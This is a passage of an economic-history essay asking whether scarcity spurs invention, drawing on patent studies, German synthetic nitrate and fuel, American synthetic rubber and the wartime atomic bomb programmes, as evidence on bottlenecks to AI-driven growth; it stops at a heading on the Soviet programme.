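Popp's long-run elasticity of patent share with respect to energy prices is 0.35, according to Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*. If energy prices double and stay there, the share of patents in the fields he studied rises by about 27 percent. The effect in Popp's 1999 draft, which used a wider set of technologies, is larger, about 50 percent. *Fueling the innovative process* reports a similar link between oil prices and patents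 for fuel-efficient cars. In some cross-country data, however, the effect of oil prices shrinks or loses statistical significance under other specifications.

Popp's result also depends on his citation-based measure of knowledge. When he replaced it with a simple time trend in the draft, the estimated effect of prices on energy-saving patents became negative. He had reason to prefer the citation measure, because patenting in most of the fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. He attributes the early decline to diminishing returns, since inventors had made the easier discoveries first and each further dollar of research achieved less.

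More patents may not save much energy. *The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001) attributes about a third of the change in industry's energy use after a price change to induced innovation, and the rest to ordinary substitution, in which firms use more of other inputs without inventing anything.

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, study the whole American economy instead of patents. They treat output as made from two inputs, fossil energy and a combination of capital and labour, and work out how productive each input must have been to explain the recorded output and prices. They estimate in the 2019 working paper that energy-saving technology improved by only 0.1 percent a year from 1949 to 1973, then by 2.54 percent a year from the start of the oil shocks until 2009.

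Their measure of this technology is

A_E = (Y/E) × (s/γ)^(ε/(ε−1))

where Y is output, E is fossil energy, s is energy's share of income, γ is a constant and ε is the elasticity of substitution within a year. They set ε at 0.02, which makes the exponent about −0.02, so even a doubling of energy's share changes the result by less than 2 percent. The measure is therefore almost the same as output per unit of fossil fuel. It counts a new nuclear power station as energy-saving technology, and also a decision to import steel that American mills used to make. Hassler and colleagues checked whether the growth of services explains the change after 1973. They found a similar bend in manufacturing alone, though a less pronounced one.

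If energy accounts for 5 percent of costs and a tenth of it disappears, output falls by about 4.5 percent at an elasticity of 0.02, compared with 0.5 percent at an elasticity of 1. Over decades, redirected research makes the economy much more flexible. In the model, energy's share of income would eventually reach 100 percent if technology did not respond to scarcity. With the estimated response, the share settles at about 7 percent, or about 14 percent under a less favourable reading of the same data, and the economy keeps growing at 1.9 percent a year.

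That is encouraging for ordinary growth but provides little evidence about explosive growth. With a fixed energy supply and an elasticity near zero, output can grow only as fast as energy-saving technology improves. Their main estimates put the maximum at about 18 percent a year, even if every researcher in the economy worked on saving energy, which is below the 30 percent that explosive growth requires. The 18 percent figure is unreliable because it lies far outside the range of the data and is close to the 20 percent they assumed as a starting point.

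### How quickly invention responds and how long it lasts

Cotton gin patents peaked in the third and fourth years of the Civil War. They first rose in 1861, but Hanlon thinks inventors were then mostly patenting ideas they already had. Popp similarly found that patents for new energy sources responded to prices within the year, and he suggests that inventors took some of these ideas "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling.

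Even a delay of two or three years is longer than the 18 months in Bostrom's fast scenario. Gins were also an easy case, because mechanics had been improving them for decades, and the British cotton industry still lost up to half its output despite the new gins. Wartime chemists who had to replace nitrate, oil and rubber faced harder problems than those mechanics. Firms also need time to install new inventions. In a model where firms can choose a new technology only when they buy new equipment, induced innovation takes more than eight years to have half its eventual effect on energy demand.

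The Napoleonic Wars provide evidence on which effects of a shock last after it ends. Between 1803 and 1815, war and blockade disrupted trade between Britain and the French Empire. Smugglers changed their routes, so some French regions gained much more protection from British competition than others, for reasons unrelated to their own industries. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the better-protected regions built more capacity in mechanised cotton spinning.

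Regions with more spinning capacity because of the blockade still had more of the industry long afterwards, and in a 2015 draft Juhász also found higher labour productivity in their spinning firms. These regions produced more industrial value per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. In an earlier summary, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, Juhász reports that French exports of cotton goods rose substantially after the peace.

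This gives the concentration reply some support, because it shows that a temporary wartime shock can have effects that last for decades. But the French firms were adopting a kind of machine that the British already had. The shock also worked by keeping out competitors, which is different from losing a raw material that nobody yet knows how to replace. Because Juhász compares regions, her results do not show whether the blockade helped French industry as a whole. Some of the gain in protected regions may have come at the expense of exposed ones.

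### Whether total invention increases

The concentration reply requires scarcity to increase total invention, not just redirect it. An extra patent for a gin adds to the total only if its inventor would not otherwise have produced something as useful.

Adding up the averages in Hanlon's draft for all eight groups of machinery gives a rough total of 120 patents a year before the war, 140 a year in 1862–65 and 140 a year in the decade after the war. Only 1861, with about 160, stands out. Gin patents were exceptionally numerous during the war, but patents for preparation and spinning machinery as a whole were not noticeably more numerous than in the decade that followed. Patents that mentioned cotton did increase compared with those for other fibres, so the industry may have produced some additional inventions. The figures do not show what the inventors of gins would have worked on without the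 war.

Popp's design does not address this question. He used each field's share of patents because changes in patent law and inventors' habits can alter the total, and a share cancels these out. But a field's share can also rise because other invention falls. Successful patent applications by Americans dropped from about 54,900 in 1971 to 31,500 in 1985, so a field that kept filing the same number would have increased its share by 74 percent. Applications did jump in most energy fields during the oil crises, so the shift was real. Some economists took the fall in the total as a sign that research was becoming less productive, while others thought inventors had become less willing to patent.

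In 1999, the economists Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins studied descriptions of air conditioners and other appliances in old Sears catalogues. They found that energy prices changed the direction of innovation for some products but not its overall rate.

Hassler and colleagues assume a fixed total amount of research, so in their model, progress in saving energy comes at the expense of other progress. They point out that this fits the 1970s, when energy-saving technology took off and progress in the technology that makes capital and labour more productive slowed down. The 2012 version of their work, *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, also reports that the two moved in opposite directions over the medium run.

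Their estimates imply that diverting research to energy saving slowed other progress only modestly. At the long-run balance in the model, giving up 0.1 percentage points of annual progress in capital and labour adds about 1.4 points of energy saving. The 2.4-point increase in energy saving after 1973 would then have reduced other progress by less than 0.2 points a year, or by about 0.4 on the less favourable reading. By common estimates, American productivity growth slowed by a percentage point or more, so diverted research could explain only part of the slowdown. Expensive oil also caused recessions and left factories idle, which would have reduced measured productivity even if no researcher had changed fields.

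Hemous and Olsen's literature review, *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, finds growing evidence that economic incentives affect the direction of technology. There is much less evidence on whether they affect the total amount of invention. Patent records that follow individual inventors could help, because they show what people worked on before they changed fields. Economists have begun to use such records to study how clean-energy inventors responded when shale gas made natural gas cheap in North America. Russia's cuts in gas deliveries to Europe in 2022 may provide another test, but inventors need years to respond, and patent offices usually take 18 months to publish an application.

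Redirecting research may be enough to overcome a single bottleneck. If power is all that holds AI back, research on cheaper electricity or more efficient chips could speed AI up even if the total amount of research stays the same. Redirection helps less if a singularity also needs rapid progress in software and robotics, because moving researchers to power leaves fewer for those fields. AI systems that do research could ease this trade-off by adding to the total, but the extra invention would then come from AI rather than scarcity.

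## Wartime substitutes for nitrate, oil and rubber

In the two world wars, enemies cut Germany off from nitrate and oil, and the United States off from natural rubber. Each time, the government got industry to make a substitute from materials the country already had. These programmes are among the best examples for the concentration reply, and their records show how long such work takes and what it costs.

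### Nitrate from air

Nitrogen compounds are needed for both fertiliser and explosives. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would soon reach the limit of its food supply unless scientists could make nitrogen fertiliser, according to LearnChemE's *Fritz Haber’s Ammonia Process*. The German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in the laboratory in 1909. By 1912 Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, had a pilot plant making a ton a day, according to Caveman Chemistry, a guide to historical chemistry. BASF opened a full-scale factory at Oppau in September 1913, and Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial* reports that it reached 20 tons a day in 1914.

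The Haber–Bosch process starts with hydrogen, which comes from passing steam over hot coke, and nitrogen from the air. Compressors squeeze the two gases to about 200 atmospheres and pass them over an iron catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction but remains unchanged, at up to 500 °C:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

High pressure raises the ammonia yield because four volumes of gas become two. Heat lowers the yield, but without it the reaction is too slow to be useful. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, osmium and uranium catalysts gave more ammonia than iron but cost much more. Factories then react the ammonia with oxygen to form nitric acid, which they use to make explosives such as TNT.

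1914-1918-Online's *Nitrate* (2014) concludes that the loss of Chilean nitrate sped up the use of processes that German scientists had already developed. Chile still supplied over half the world's nitrogen in 1913, according to 1914-1918-Online. Germany used about 222,500 tons that year, including 116,000 from Chile and only about 4,000 from Oppau.

Neither Germany's army nor its chemical industry had planned for a long war. In November 1914 explosives makers needed 20,000 tons of Chilean nitrate, and the stock that Germany had captured at Antwerp would have lasted them about a month. In December the British navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, and no more Chilean nitrate reached Germany.

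The government offered BASF a subsidy of six million marks to expand. It also paid for two state-owned factories that used an older method, in which hot calcium carbide absorbs nitrogen to form cyanamide, and steam then turns the cyanamide into ammonia. This method needed simpler equipment than Haber–Bosch but much more energy. Walther Rathenau, the industrialist in charge of raw materials, preferred it because it had been in use longer.

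By January 1916 Oppau was making 80 tons of ammonia a day, enough to supply about 24,000 tons of nitrogen a year, a fifth of what Chile had supplied. BASF had planned before the war to reach roughly that rate by the end of 1915, so the war did little in its first year and a half to raise Oppau's output above what it would have been in peacetime. The larger gain came after BASF opened a second plant at Leuna in 1917. According to Mental Floss, Germany's wartime capacity was 500,000 tons of ammonia a year, though actual output was well below that. Even half that capacity would have supplied nearly as much nitrogen as Germany used in 1913.

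All of this depended on coal, which supplied both hydrogen and power, but coal ran short too. Early in 1917 a factory that made nitric acid with electric arcs closed, mainly because it could not get enough brown coal. Power shortages also cut cyanamide production.

Britain and France needed explosives as badly as Germany did, but they still received Chilean nitrate, and neither built a comparable ammonia industry during the war. Germany built its industry more because of the blockade than because of the war itself.

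At the Versailles peace talks, Bosch persuaded the French not to close the Oppau and Leuna plants, but he had to let them use the ammonia patent, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*. The process spread because it made fertiliser cheaply, and the world now produces about 180 million tons of ammonia a year.

### Petrol from coal

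Germany had plenty of coal but very little oil. Coal has fewer than one hydrogen atom for each carbon atom, and petrol has about two, so turning coal into petrol takes a lot of hydrogen. The historian Krammer (1978) explains in *Fueling the Third Reich* that German chemists had learned from work on ammonia how to make cheap hydrogen from coal, run factories at high pressure and use catalysts.

In 1913, Friedrich Bergius patented a way to make liquid fuel from coal. In his process, called hydrogenation, coal mixed with oil reacts with hydrogen at 200 to 700 atmospheres and 400 to 600 °C. The large molecules in the coal break up, and the fragments take on hydrogen and become liquid. Matthias Pier of BASF made this work on an industrial scale, and the first tank car of petrol from coal left Leuna in 1927, according to BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung*.

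In 1923, Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch found another way to make liquid fuel from coal. Steam breaks the coal down into carbon monoxide and hydrogen. These gases then pass over a catalyst at about 200 °C and up to 20 atmospheres and combine into hydrocarbon chains. The historian Stranges reports in *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45* that the process gave good diesel oil and wax but poor petrol. Hydrogenation gave good motor and aviation petrol, so it received most of the investment.

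Either process required acres of pipes, ovens and compressors, and a plant could cost tens of millions of marks. In a contract that Krammer dates to 1934, the Nazi government guaranteed prices and a market for ten years to the chemical company IG Farben, which BASF had joined. In return, IG Farben agreed to raise its output to 350,000 tons a year. The government also forced brown-coal companies to pay for further plants. By the end of 1936, its import duty on petrol equalled 30 cents a US gallon, when American drivers paid about 19 cents at the pump. The duty suggests that petrol from coal could not compete without protection, though it does not measure the difference in cost because it also raised revenue.

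IG Farben used concentration-camp prisoners to build a plant for synthetic rubber and fuel beside Auschwitz, and many thousands of them died.

In 1936 Hermann Göring took charge of fuel under a plan that was supposed to free Germany from foreign supplies within eighteen months. In 1943, hydrogenation produced 3.1 million tons and the Fischer–Tropsch process 0.4 million, according to *Synthetic Fuels in Germany* (1946). Together they supplied 56 percent of the oil Germany produced. The same article reports that wartime managers concentrated on output instead of new processes, and finds no advance that would have made either method cheaper. Germany also relied on foreign technology. IG Farben acknowledged in 1944 that it could make tetraethyl lead, an additive for high-performance petrol, only because Americans had built it plants shortly before the war.

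Hydrogenation plants supplied nearly all the aviation petrol of the Luftwaffe, the German air force, but they were large, fixed targets. By the end of the war Germany had built twelve of them and nine Fischer–Tropsch plants. Concentrating production in so few places made it easier to stop, and by July 1944 Allied bombers had hit every major site. Aviation petrol from the synthetic plants fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*. The Luftwaffe had to shorten pilot training, and army vehicles ran out of fuel on the battlefield. The raids also reduced the supply of explosives, because Leuna made ammonia as well as fuel.

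The US Bureau of Mines' *Report On Investigations by Fuels and Lubricants Teams At The I.G. Farbenindustrie* (1946) describes how American teams went through German laboratories and factories after the war to learn their methods. But because oil was cheap, almost nobody built synthetic fuel plants. The main exception was South Africa, which had coal but no oil and feared an embargo. It began making fuel by the Fischer–Tropsch method in 1955. Krammer's research was part of a project that began after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when engineers hoped the German records might be useful again.

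### Rubber from alcohol and oil

By April 1942 Japan had taken the plantations that supplied 97 percent of America's natural rubber. The economic historian Field argues in *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (2026) that no other wartime shortage left the country with so few alternatives. The United States had used 781,000 long tons of rubber in 1941 (a long ton is 1,016 kilograms), and its stock peaked at 634,000.

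According to *Synthetic Rubber*, Solo's 1959 study for the US Senate, Russia and Germany had already developed industrial methods for making butadiene, a gas whose molecules can join into rubbery chains. IG Farben combined it with a liquid called styrene to make Buna S, which Germans were using in tyres by 1938. Standard Oil of New Jersey obtained the American rights through its agreements with IG Farben.

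Standard Oil offered the American government a plan for making synthetic rubber, but Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agencies, cancelled the programme in February 1941 because he thought the plants too expensive. In May the government ordered factories that could make 40,000 long tons a year. During the first half of 1942 it raised planned capacity to 805,000 long tons, as Hucks (1947) of the Office of Rubber Reserve recounts.

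The Americans called their version of Buna S "GR-S". It was three parts butadiene to one part styrene. Companies already made styrene, so butadiene was the difficulty. Some plants made it by passing alcohol vapour over a catalyst:

2C₂H₅OH → C₄H₆ + 2H₂O + H₂

Others removed hydrogen from butylene, a gas from oil refineries:

C₄H₈ → C₄H₆ + H₂

Workers mixed the butadiene and styrene in soapy water until they joined into long chains, then separated and dried the rubber. Tyre makers blended it with natural rubber and carbon black and heated it with sulphur so it would keep its shape.

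In August 1942 President Roosevelt asked the financier Bernard Baruch and two scientists who were university presidents to review the rubber programme. In *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) calculated that stocks and imports would provide 631,000 long tons by January 1944, but that the armed forces and other essential users would need 842,000. Synthetic rubber had to supply the remaining 211,000. They called for a single administrator and about 1.1 million tons of capacity, and ruled out switching to new processes because that would cause delay.

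They also recommended petrol rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles an hour. The country had enough petrol, but slower and shorter journeys would make tyres last longer. American consumption of new rubber had already halved in 1942. The country got by on using less rubber and drawing down its stock until the new plants were ready.

| Year | Butadiene (short tons) | Share from alcohol | GR-S (long tons) |
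|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | — | — | under 4,000 |
| 1943 | 157,000 | 82% | 181,000 |
| 1944 | 558,000 | 65% | roughly 700,000 |
| 1945 | 575,000 | — | 725,000 to 756,000 |

Most of these figures come from Solo. The 1944 rubber figure is an estimate based on the butadiene supply, and the higher 1945 figure is from ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008).

Synthetic rubber output grew very fast, but in 1943, the year that mattered most to the planners, it reached only 40 percent of the 450,000 tons of GR-S that the Baruch committee wanted. Plants that used petroleum needed the same refinery gases, equipment and workers as the programme for high-octane aviation fuel. Alcohol plants were simpler to build. One at Institute, West Virginia, was producing butadiene less than ten months after construction began in April 1942, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. Some alcohol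 plants eventually ran at twice their rated capacity, which was possible because American farmers had large grain surpluses left from the Depression that could be fermented into alcohol. Field thinks the D-Day landings of June 1944 could hardly have gone ahead without this alcohol.

The committee often gets credit for decisions that came earlier. TIME's wartime report *Rubber Toward a Triumph* noted that the first 250,000 tons of annual capacity predated the committee's work.

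The main companies agreed to pool their patents and technical knowledge. According to the Polymer Science Learning Center, an educational website, never before had so many American companies agreed to share trade secrets. Pooling let construction begin without years of negotiation, but Solo argues that it also discouraged improvement, because a company earned the same fee whether or not it found a better method and had to share whatever it found. By 1952 the government had spent $41 million on rubber research, yet Solo traces the most important postwar advances to companies working outside the official programme.

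Synthetic rubber was also a poor replacement for some uses. Experts had told the committee that products would need at most 10 percent natural rubber, but by the end of the war they needed about 30 percent, and aircraft tyres had to be entirely natural. At 30 percent, the 93,650 long tons of natural rubber left at the end of 1944 would have lasted little more than five months at that year's rate of rubber use without new imports, while unused synthetic rubber piled up. Blends also took up to a third more labour to process. Field (2022), in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, counts the loss of rubber among the reasons why American manufacturing productivity fell during the war.

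The journal American Affairs calls the synthetic rubber programme one of the most successful industrial policies in American history and puts its cost at about a third of the Manhattan Project's. That figure includes only the roughly $700 million spent on building 51 plants. Field includes two years of operation and puts the total above $2 billion, as much as the atomic bomb.

Field calculates that before the war the government could have spent about $780 million to buy and store as much natural rubber as the synthetic plants later made. His estimate assumes that the price would have stayed at 20 cents a pound, although the purchase would have exceeded America's record annual imports. But even at double that price, the stockpile would have saved almost $800 million and avoided the problem of blending. The government would have had to buy the rubber before knowing it would be needed, and to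 replace old stock, since natural rubber keeps for only three to five years.

The synthetic rubber industry continued after the war, mostly using petroleum as its raw material. Natural rubber remained important, and the American government rushed to stockpile it again when the Korean War began in 1950.

### What the emergencies added

| | Ammonia | Petrol from coal | Synthetic rubber |
|---|---|---|---|
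| Progress before the emergency | Factory running in 1913 | First petrol from Leuna in 1927 | German tyres by 1938 |
| From state commitment to large supply | Two to three years | Seven to nine years | About two years |
| Main resource used instead | Coal | Coal | Grain alcohol, then petroleum |
| After the shortage | Spread worldwide | Mostly disappeared | Became a lasting industry |

Before governments committed to these programmes, chemists had already made each substance, and engineers had built at least one working plant for it somewhere in the world. Governments then sped up the move to mass production by guaranteeing sales, paying for factories and supplying them with scarce materials. These cases therefore can't show that a state could produce a breakthrough on demand.

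Each programme also relied on another resource that remained plentiful. Germany could replace Chilean nitrate and foreign oil only by using more coal, and the United States needed surplus grain to make synthetic rubber while refineries were overloaded. These cases support the concentration reply when one material runs short, but they support it much less when energy as a whole runs short, because every substitute here took a great deal of energy to make.

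Whether a substitute survived depended on its peacetime price. Synthetic ammonia and rubber could compete with natural supplies, but petrol from coal could not, despite many more years of state support. The German fuel programme still left behind engineering knowledge, just as work on ammonia had earlier produced knowledge used to make fuel. This is some evidence of progress beyond the original product, though only in one branch of chemistry.

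Some of the shortages in the present AI build-out resemble the wartime ones. Manufacturers already know how to make transformers, gas turbines and memory chips, so a determined government could probably speed up their production. The wartime substitutes offer no precedent for a forecast that relies on commercial fusion power, because nobody yet has a working plant to copy.

### Substitutes that failed

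All three programmes eventually produced large quantities, which is one reason historians write about them. Failed substitutes leave fewer factories and attract less attention, so looking only at famous cases makes success seem more likely than it was. The American rubber effort gives a fairer picture because its planners tried many approaches at once and recorded what they expected.

| Source of rubber | What planners expected | What happened |
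|---|---|---|
| Butyl, a rubber made mostly from refinery gas | 60,000 tons in 1943 | 1,373 tons |
| Wild rubber from Latin America | 60,000 tons in 1943 and 120,000 in 1944 | 26,200 and 32,800 tons |
| Neoprene | Tyres for military vehicles | The armed forces kept it as a last resort |
| Thiokol, for new tyre treads | 60,000 tons a year | Officials cancelled the programme |
| Guayule, a desert shrub | Up to 80,000 tons a year | Farmers ploughed most of it under |

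Guayule, a rubber-producing shrub, was a reasonable substitute to try, since it had supplied about a fifth of the raw material for American rubber goods in 1910. Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, recommended in 1930 that the government subsidise 400,000 acres of it in case war cut off Asian rubber, but nothing came of his report. Congress voted $45 million for the crop in March 1942, three weeks after Singapore fell. Extra money could bring an alcohol plant into operation sooner, but guayule takes four years to mature regardless of funding, and the war ended before most of it was ready.

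Germany's food supply in the First World War was a far more serious failure. The blockade cut off imported food, animal feed and nitrate, and the army took men and horses from farms. Factories turned much more of their synthetic ammonia into explosives than into fertiliser. Cyanamide could also fertilise crops, but many farmers disliked it, and they had no suitable machine for spreading it until the end of 1915. Bakers stretched their flour with potatoes. When the potato harvest failed in 1916, people lived on turnips usually fed to cattle. By most estimates, hunger and the diseases that came with it killed several hundred thousand civilians.

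Synthetic nitrate was Germany's best-known wartime substitute, but its success contributed to the failure with food. Farmers could not use the nitrogen that went into shells, so supplying the army reduced the harvest.

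## Four atomic bomb programmes with different resources

Chemists had made synthetic nitrate, petrol and rubber before governments paid to produce them in bulk, but nobody had built an atomic bomb or even a nuclear reactor when the Second World War began. The United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all worked on atomic bombs with very different means, so their programmes are a harder test of how far concentrated effort can make up for scarce resources.

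All four programmes started from the same published discovery. In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons can split uranium atoms. Physicists soon realised that each split might release neutrons that would split more atoms, in a chain reaction. A bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain a very fast chain reaction. One such material is uranium-235, but it makes up only one in 140 atoms of natural uranium, and ordinary chemistry can't separate it from the rest. Another is plutonium, which a reactor makes from the common kind of uranium. The reactors of the 1940s needed a moderator to slow the neutrons, either very pure graphite or heavy water.

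| | United States | Germany | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Committee in 1939, full project in 1942 | April 1939 | 1940–41 | Small programme in 1942–43, full effort from August 1945 |
| Spending | $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 | About $2 million | Small, no reliable total | Very large, no reliable total |
| People | 125,000 at the peak, about 500,000 in all | About 70 scientists in 1942 | Small laboratory teams | Perhaps 600,000 in all |
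| Uranium | Rich ore from the Belgian Congo | Over 1,000 tons of captured ore | Very little | Very little until 1945, then German stocks and new mines |
| Electricity and industry | Plentiful and safe from bombers | Large but overstretched | Short of copper, fuel and power | Badly damaged by the war |
| Political priority | Highest from 1942 | Low after 1942 | Low | Low until 1945, then highest |
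| Outcome | First test in July 1945 | No working reactor | No bomb material | First test in August 1949 |

### How the Manhattan Project worked

President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him in a letter that Germany might build a bomb (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). The work stayed small for two years. In December 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, decided that the chance of getting a bomb during the war justified an "all out" effort, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

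The army took charge in August 1942 and appointed General Leslie Groves to lead the project in September. Within days he had ordered 1,250 tons of Congo ore already in storage on Staten Island, New York, and bought the land for a factory town at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

A report that Roosevelt approved in June 1942 listed four ways to make fissile material. Nobody knew which would work in time, so the project built plants for several of them at once.

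| Plant | How it worked | Cost to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Pumps pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass slightly faster | $512 million |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Magnets bent beams of charged uranium atoms, the lighter ones more sharply | $478 million |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Lighter molecules drifted towards the hot wall of a column that was hot on one side and cold on the other | $16 million |
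| Hanford, Washington State | Reactors with graphite moderators turned uranium into plutonium | $390 million |
| Four heavy water plants | A backup moderator in case graphite failed | $27 million |

In 1945 the three Oak Ridge plants worked in sequence, each enriching the uranium further for the next. They produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, while Hanford produced the plutonium for the test bomb and the Nagasaki bomb. Hanford and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, together accounted for only about a quarter of the project's spending. In hindsight the project could have built a plutonium bomb for much less than it spent, but in 1942 it was funding several methods in case some failed.

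Construction also began before the research was complete. Builders started on K-25 in 1943 without a usable material for its barriers. Work at Hanford was well advanced in mid-1944 when physicists at Los Alamos found that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium. They had to develop another. Overlapping the stages saved years but risked building a useless factory.

The Manhattan Project was also very expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the original estimate for 1942 to 1944 at about $148 million. Actual spending in those years was about $1.3 billion, nearly nine times as much. In February 1944, congressional leaders in effect gave the project a blank cheque without knowing what it was for.

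### First call on materials

The War Production Board gave military orders priority ratings, and manufacturers had to fill orders according to their rating. According to the official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the army organisation that ran the project, the project at first received an AA-3 rating in July 1942, the same as other war construction. This was partly because a higher rating would have attracted attention. Higher ratings were for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft, aviation fuel and synthetic rubber.

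The project's real advantage was its power to give the highest rating, AAA, to any single order it could not otherwise get in time. No other programme could do this on its own authority. Early in 1943, for example, the project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 percent of the company's orders already had an AA-1 rating, so officers raised the project's orders to AAA. In the five months from October 1944, the project accounted for 41 percent of all AAA orders by value. Yet over the project's life, its AAA orders came to $77 million, under 4 percent of its spending. It needed absolute priority for a few critical items and bought most of the rest through normal wartime channels.

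Copper was one of the worst shortages. The Y-12 magnets needed thousands of tons for their coils, and the army also needed copper for shells. The project borrowed silver, which conducts electricity slightly better, from the US Treasury instead. *Bullion to B-fields*, by the physicist Cameron Reed, describes how contractors melted down more than 14,000 tons of bullion between October 1942 and September 1944 and cast it into parts for Y-12.

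The Manhattan District valued the silver at about $250 million, close to what the government had paid for it. Y-12's *Our Hidden Past* gives $600 million, which is nearer to its value at the official price, which was several times the market price. The plant returned all but 67 tons after the war.

The loan was an ingenious substitution, but it depended on the Treasury's large stock of idle silver. The Treasury had enough to plan on lending more than 40,000 tons to war plants, according to Time's *Mining Silver in Uniform*. Silver also fixed only one bottleneck, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Y-12 still had persistent shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators.

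### A small share of a very large economy

The Manhattan Project was large but used little of the American economy. In its peak year it took 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service gives that year as 1946, but monthly accounts put the peak in 1944, when the project spent $939 million, and the percentages fit 1944. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* shows that the United States spent more than three times as much on tanks as on the project.

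The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, about 0.2 percent of the US labour force. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) estimates from hiring records that about half a million people worked on it before the war ended. The total is much larger than the peak because 17 to 20 percent of construction workers at the main sites left every month.

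Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan District, later wrote that Oak Ridge used a seventh of the country's electricity. Reed checked this against official statistics in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* and found that the site used only about 0.9 percent even in August 1945, its busiest month, when demand averaged 269 megawatts. He suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of the regional supplier's capacity, which was about an eighth.

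The same project would have been a heavier burden elsewhere. By common estimates, the American economy in 1944 was about three and a half times the size of Germany's, four times the Soviet Union's and eight times Japan's. Matching the project's peak year would have taken about 1.4 percent of German output, 1.7 percent of Soviet output and over 3 percent of Japanese output. Governments that were already spending more than half of national output on war could probably have found the money, but spare engineers, copper and generators would have been much harder to find.

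### Why Germany failed

The German government gave up on building a bomb during the war in 1942, so later sabotage and bombing don't explain the decision. Norwegian commandos damaged Germany's main source of heavy water, at Vemork in occupied Norway, in February 1943, and American bombers attacked it that November. These attacks did hamper reactor research. In their last experiment, at Haigerloch in early 1945, German physicists had about 1.5 tons each of uranium and heavy water, too little to sustain a chain reaction.

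Some explanations cite scientific mistakes. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had left Germany and worked on the British and American bomb. Peierls thought that Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues never carefully estimated how much fissile material a bomb needs, and so overestimated the difficulty. They also rejected graphite as a moderator because of a faulty measurement, which left them dependent on heavy water.

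The missing calculation may have been as much a result of low priority as a cause of failure. In August 1945 the British were holding Heisenberg and other German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recording them. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg's first explanation of the bomb was completely wrong, but he soon worked out the right answer. According to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, the physicist Hans Bethe concluded from this that Heisenberg could have done the calculation during the war if he had tried, and so could not have been working on a bomb.

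The graphite mistake did more harm because Germany had no alternative route. The United States spent $27 million, about thirteen times the German programme's entire budget, on heavy water in case graphite failed.

*Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), which defends Heisenberg, attributes the 1942 decision to resources. He had concluded that a bomb was possible but would take too much industry and too many years to build during the war. Events largely support his conclusion. The United States, which had far more industry and was not being bombed, made an all-out effort from 1942 and still did not test its first weapon until two months after Germany surrendered.

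Still, Germany had more choice than this implies. It held over 1,000 tons of captured uranium ore, nearly as much as Groves bought in September 1942. It also spent roughly a quarter of the Manhattan Project's cost on the V-2 rocket and built 21 synthetic fuel plants. The government could concentrate effort, but it chose other projects.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, argues that the most important fact is that Germany never came close to turning laboratory work into an industrial programme. The best explanation is that officials gave the work low priority, based on a fairly realistic judgement about time and resources. If they had chosen to build plants like those at Oak Ridge, bombing would have mattered far more. Allied bombers crippled Germany's synthetic fuel plants within months, and a plant like K-25 would have been hard to hide.

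### Why Japan failed

Japan had capable physicists. Yoshio Nishina, who had worked in European laboratories, led research for the army in Tokyo, and Bunsaku Arakatsu led a separate project for the navy in Kyoto. Japanese scientists built several cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for nuclear experiments. But according to Gosling, the bomb research could not remain a high priority as shortages grew.

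The two men's teams had very little uranium. Japan looked for ore at home and in its empire, and asked Germany for some. A German submarine set out with about 560 kilograms of uranium oxide in 1945, but it surrendered to the Americans on the way. Japanese scientists had estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would take about a tenth of the country's electricity and half of its copper. Oak Ridge used under 1 percent of American electricity, and the Americans could borrow silver when copper ran short.

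Nishina's team tried to separate uranium by thermal diffusion, using a gas version of the method at S-50. The apparatus had produced no useful material by April 1945, when an American air raid destroyed it and ended an effort that was already failing. A Japanese navy committee had concluded in 1943 that even the United States probably could not build a bomb during the war. Scarcity explains Japan's failure better than Germany's, because a higher priority would not have given Japan uranium or another source of copper.

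### How the Soviet Union succeeded

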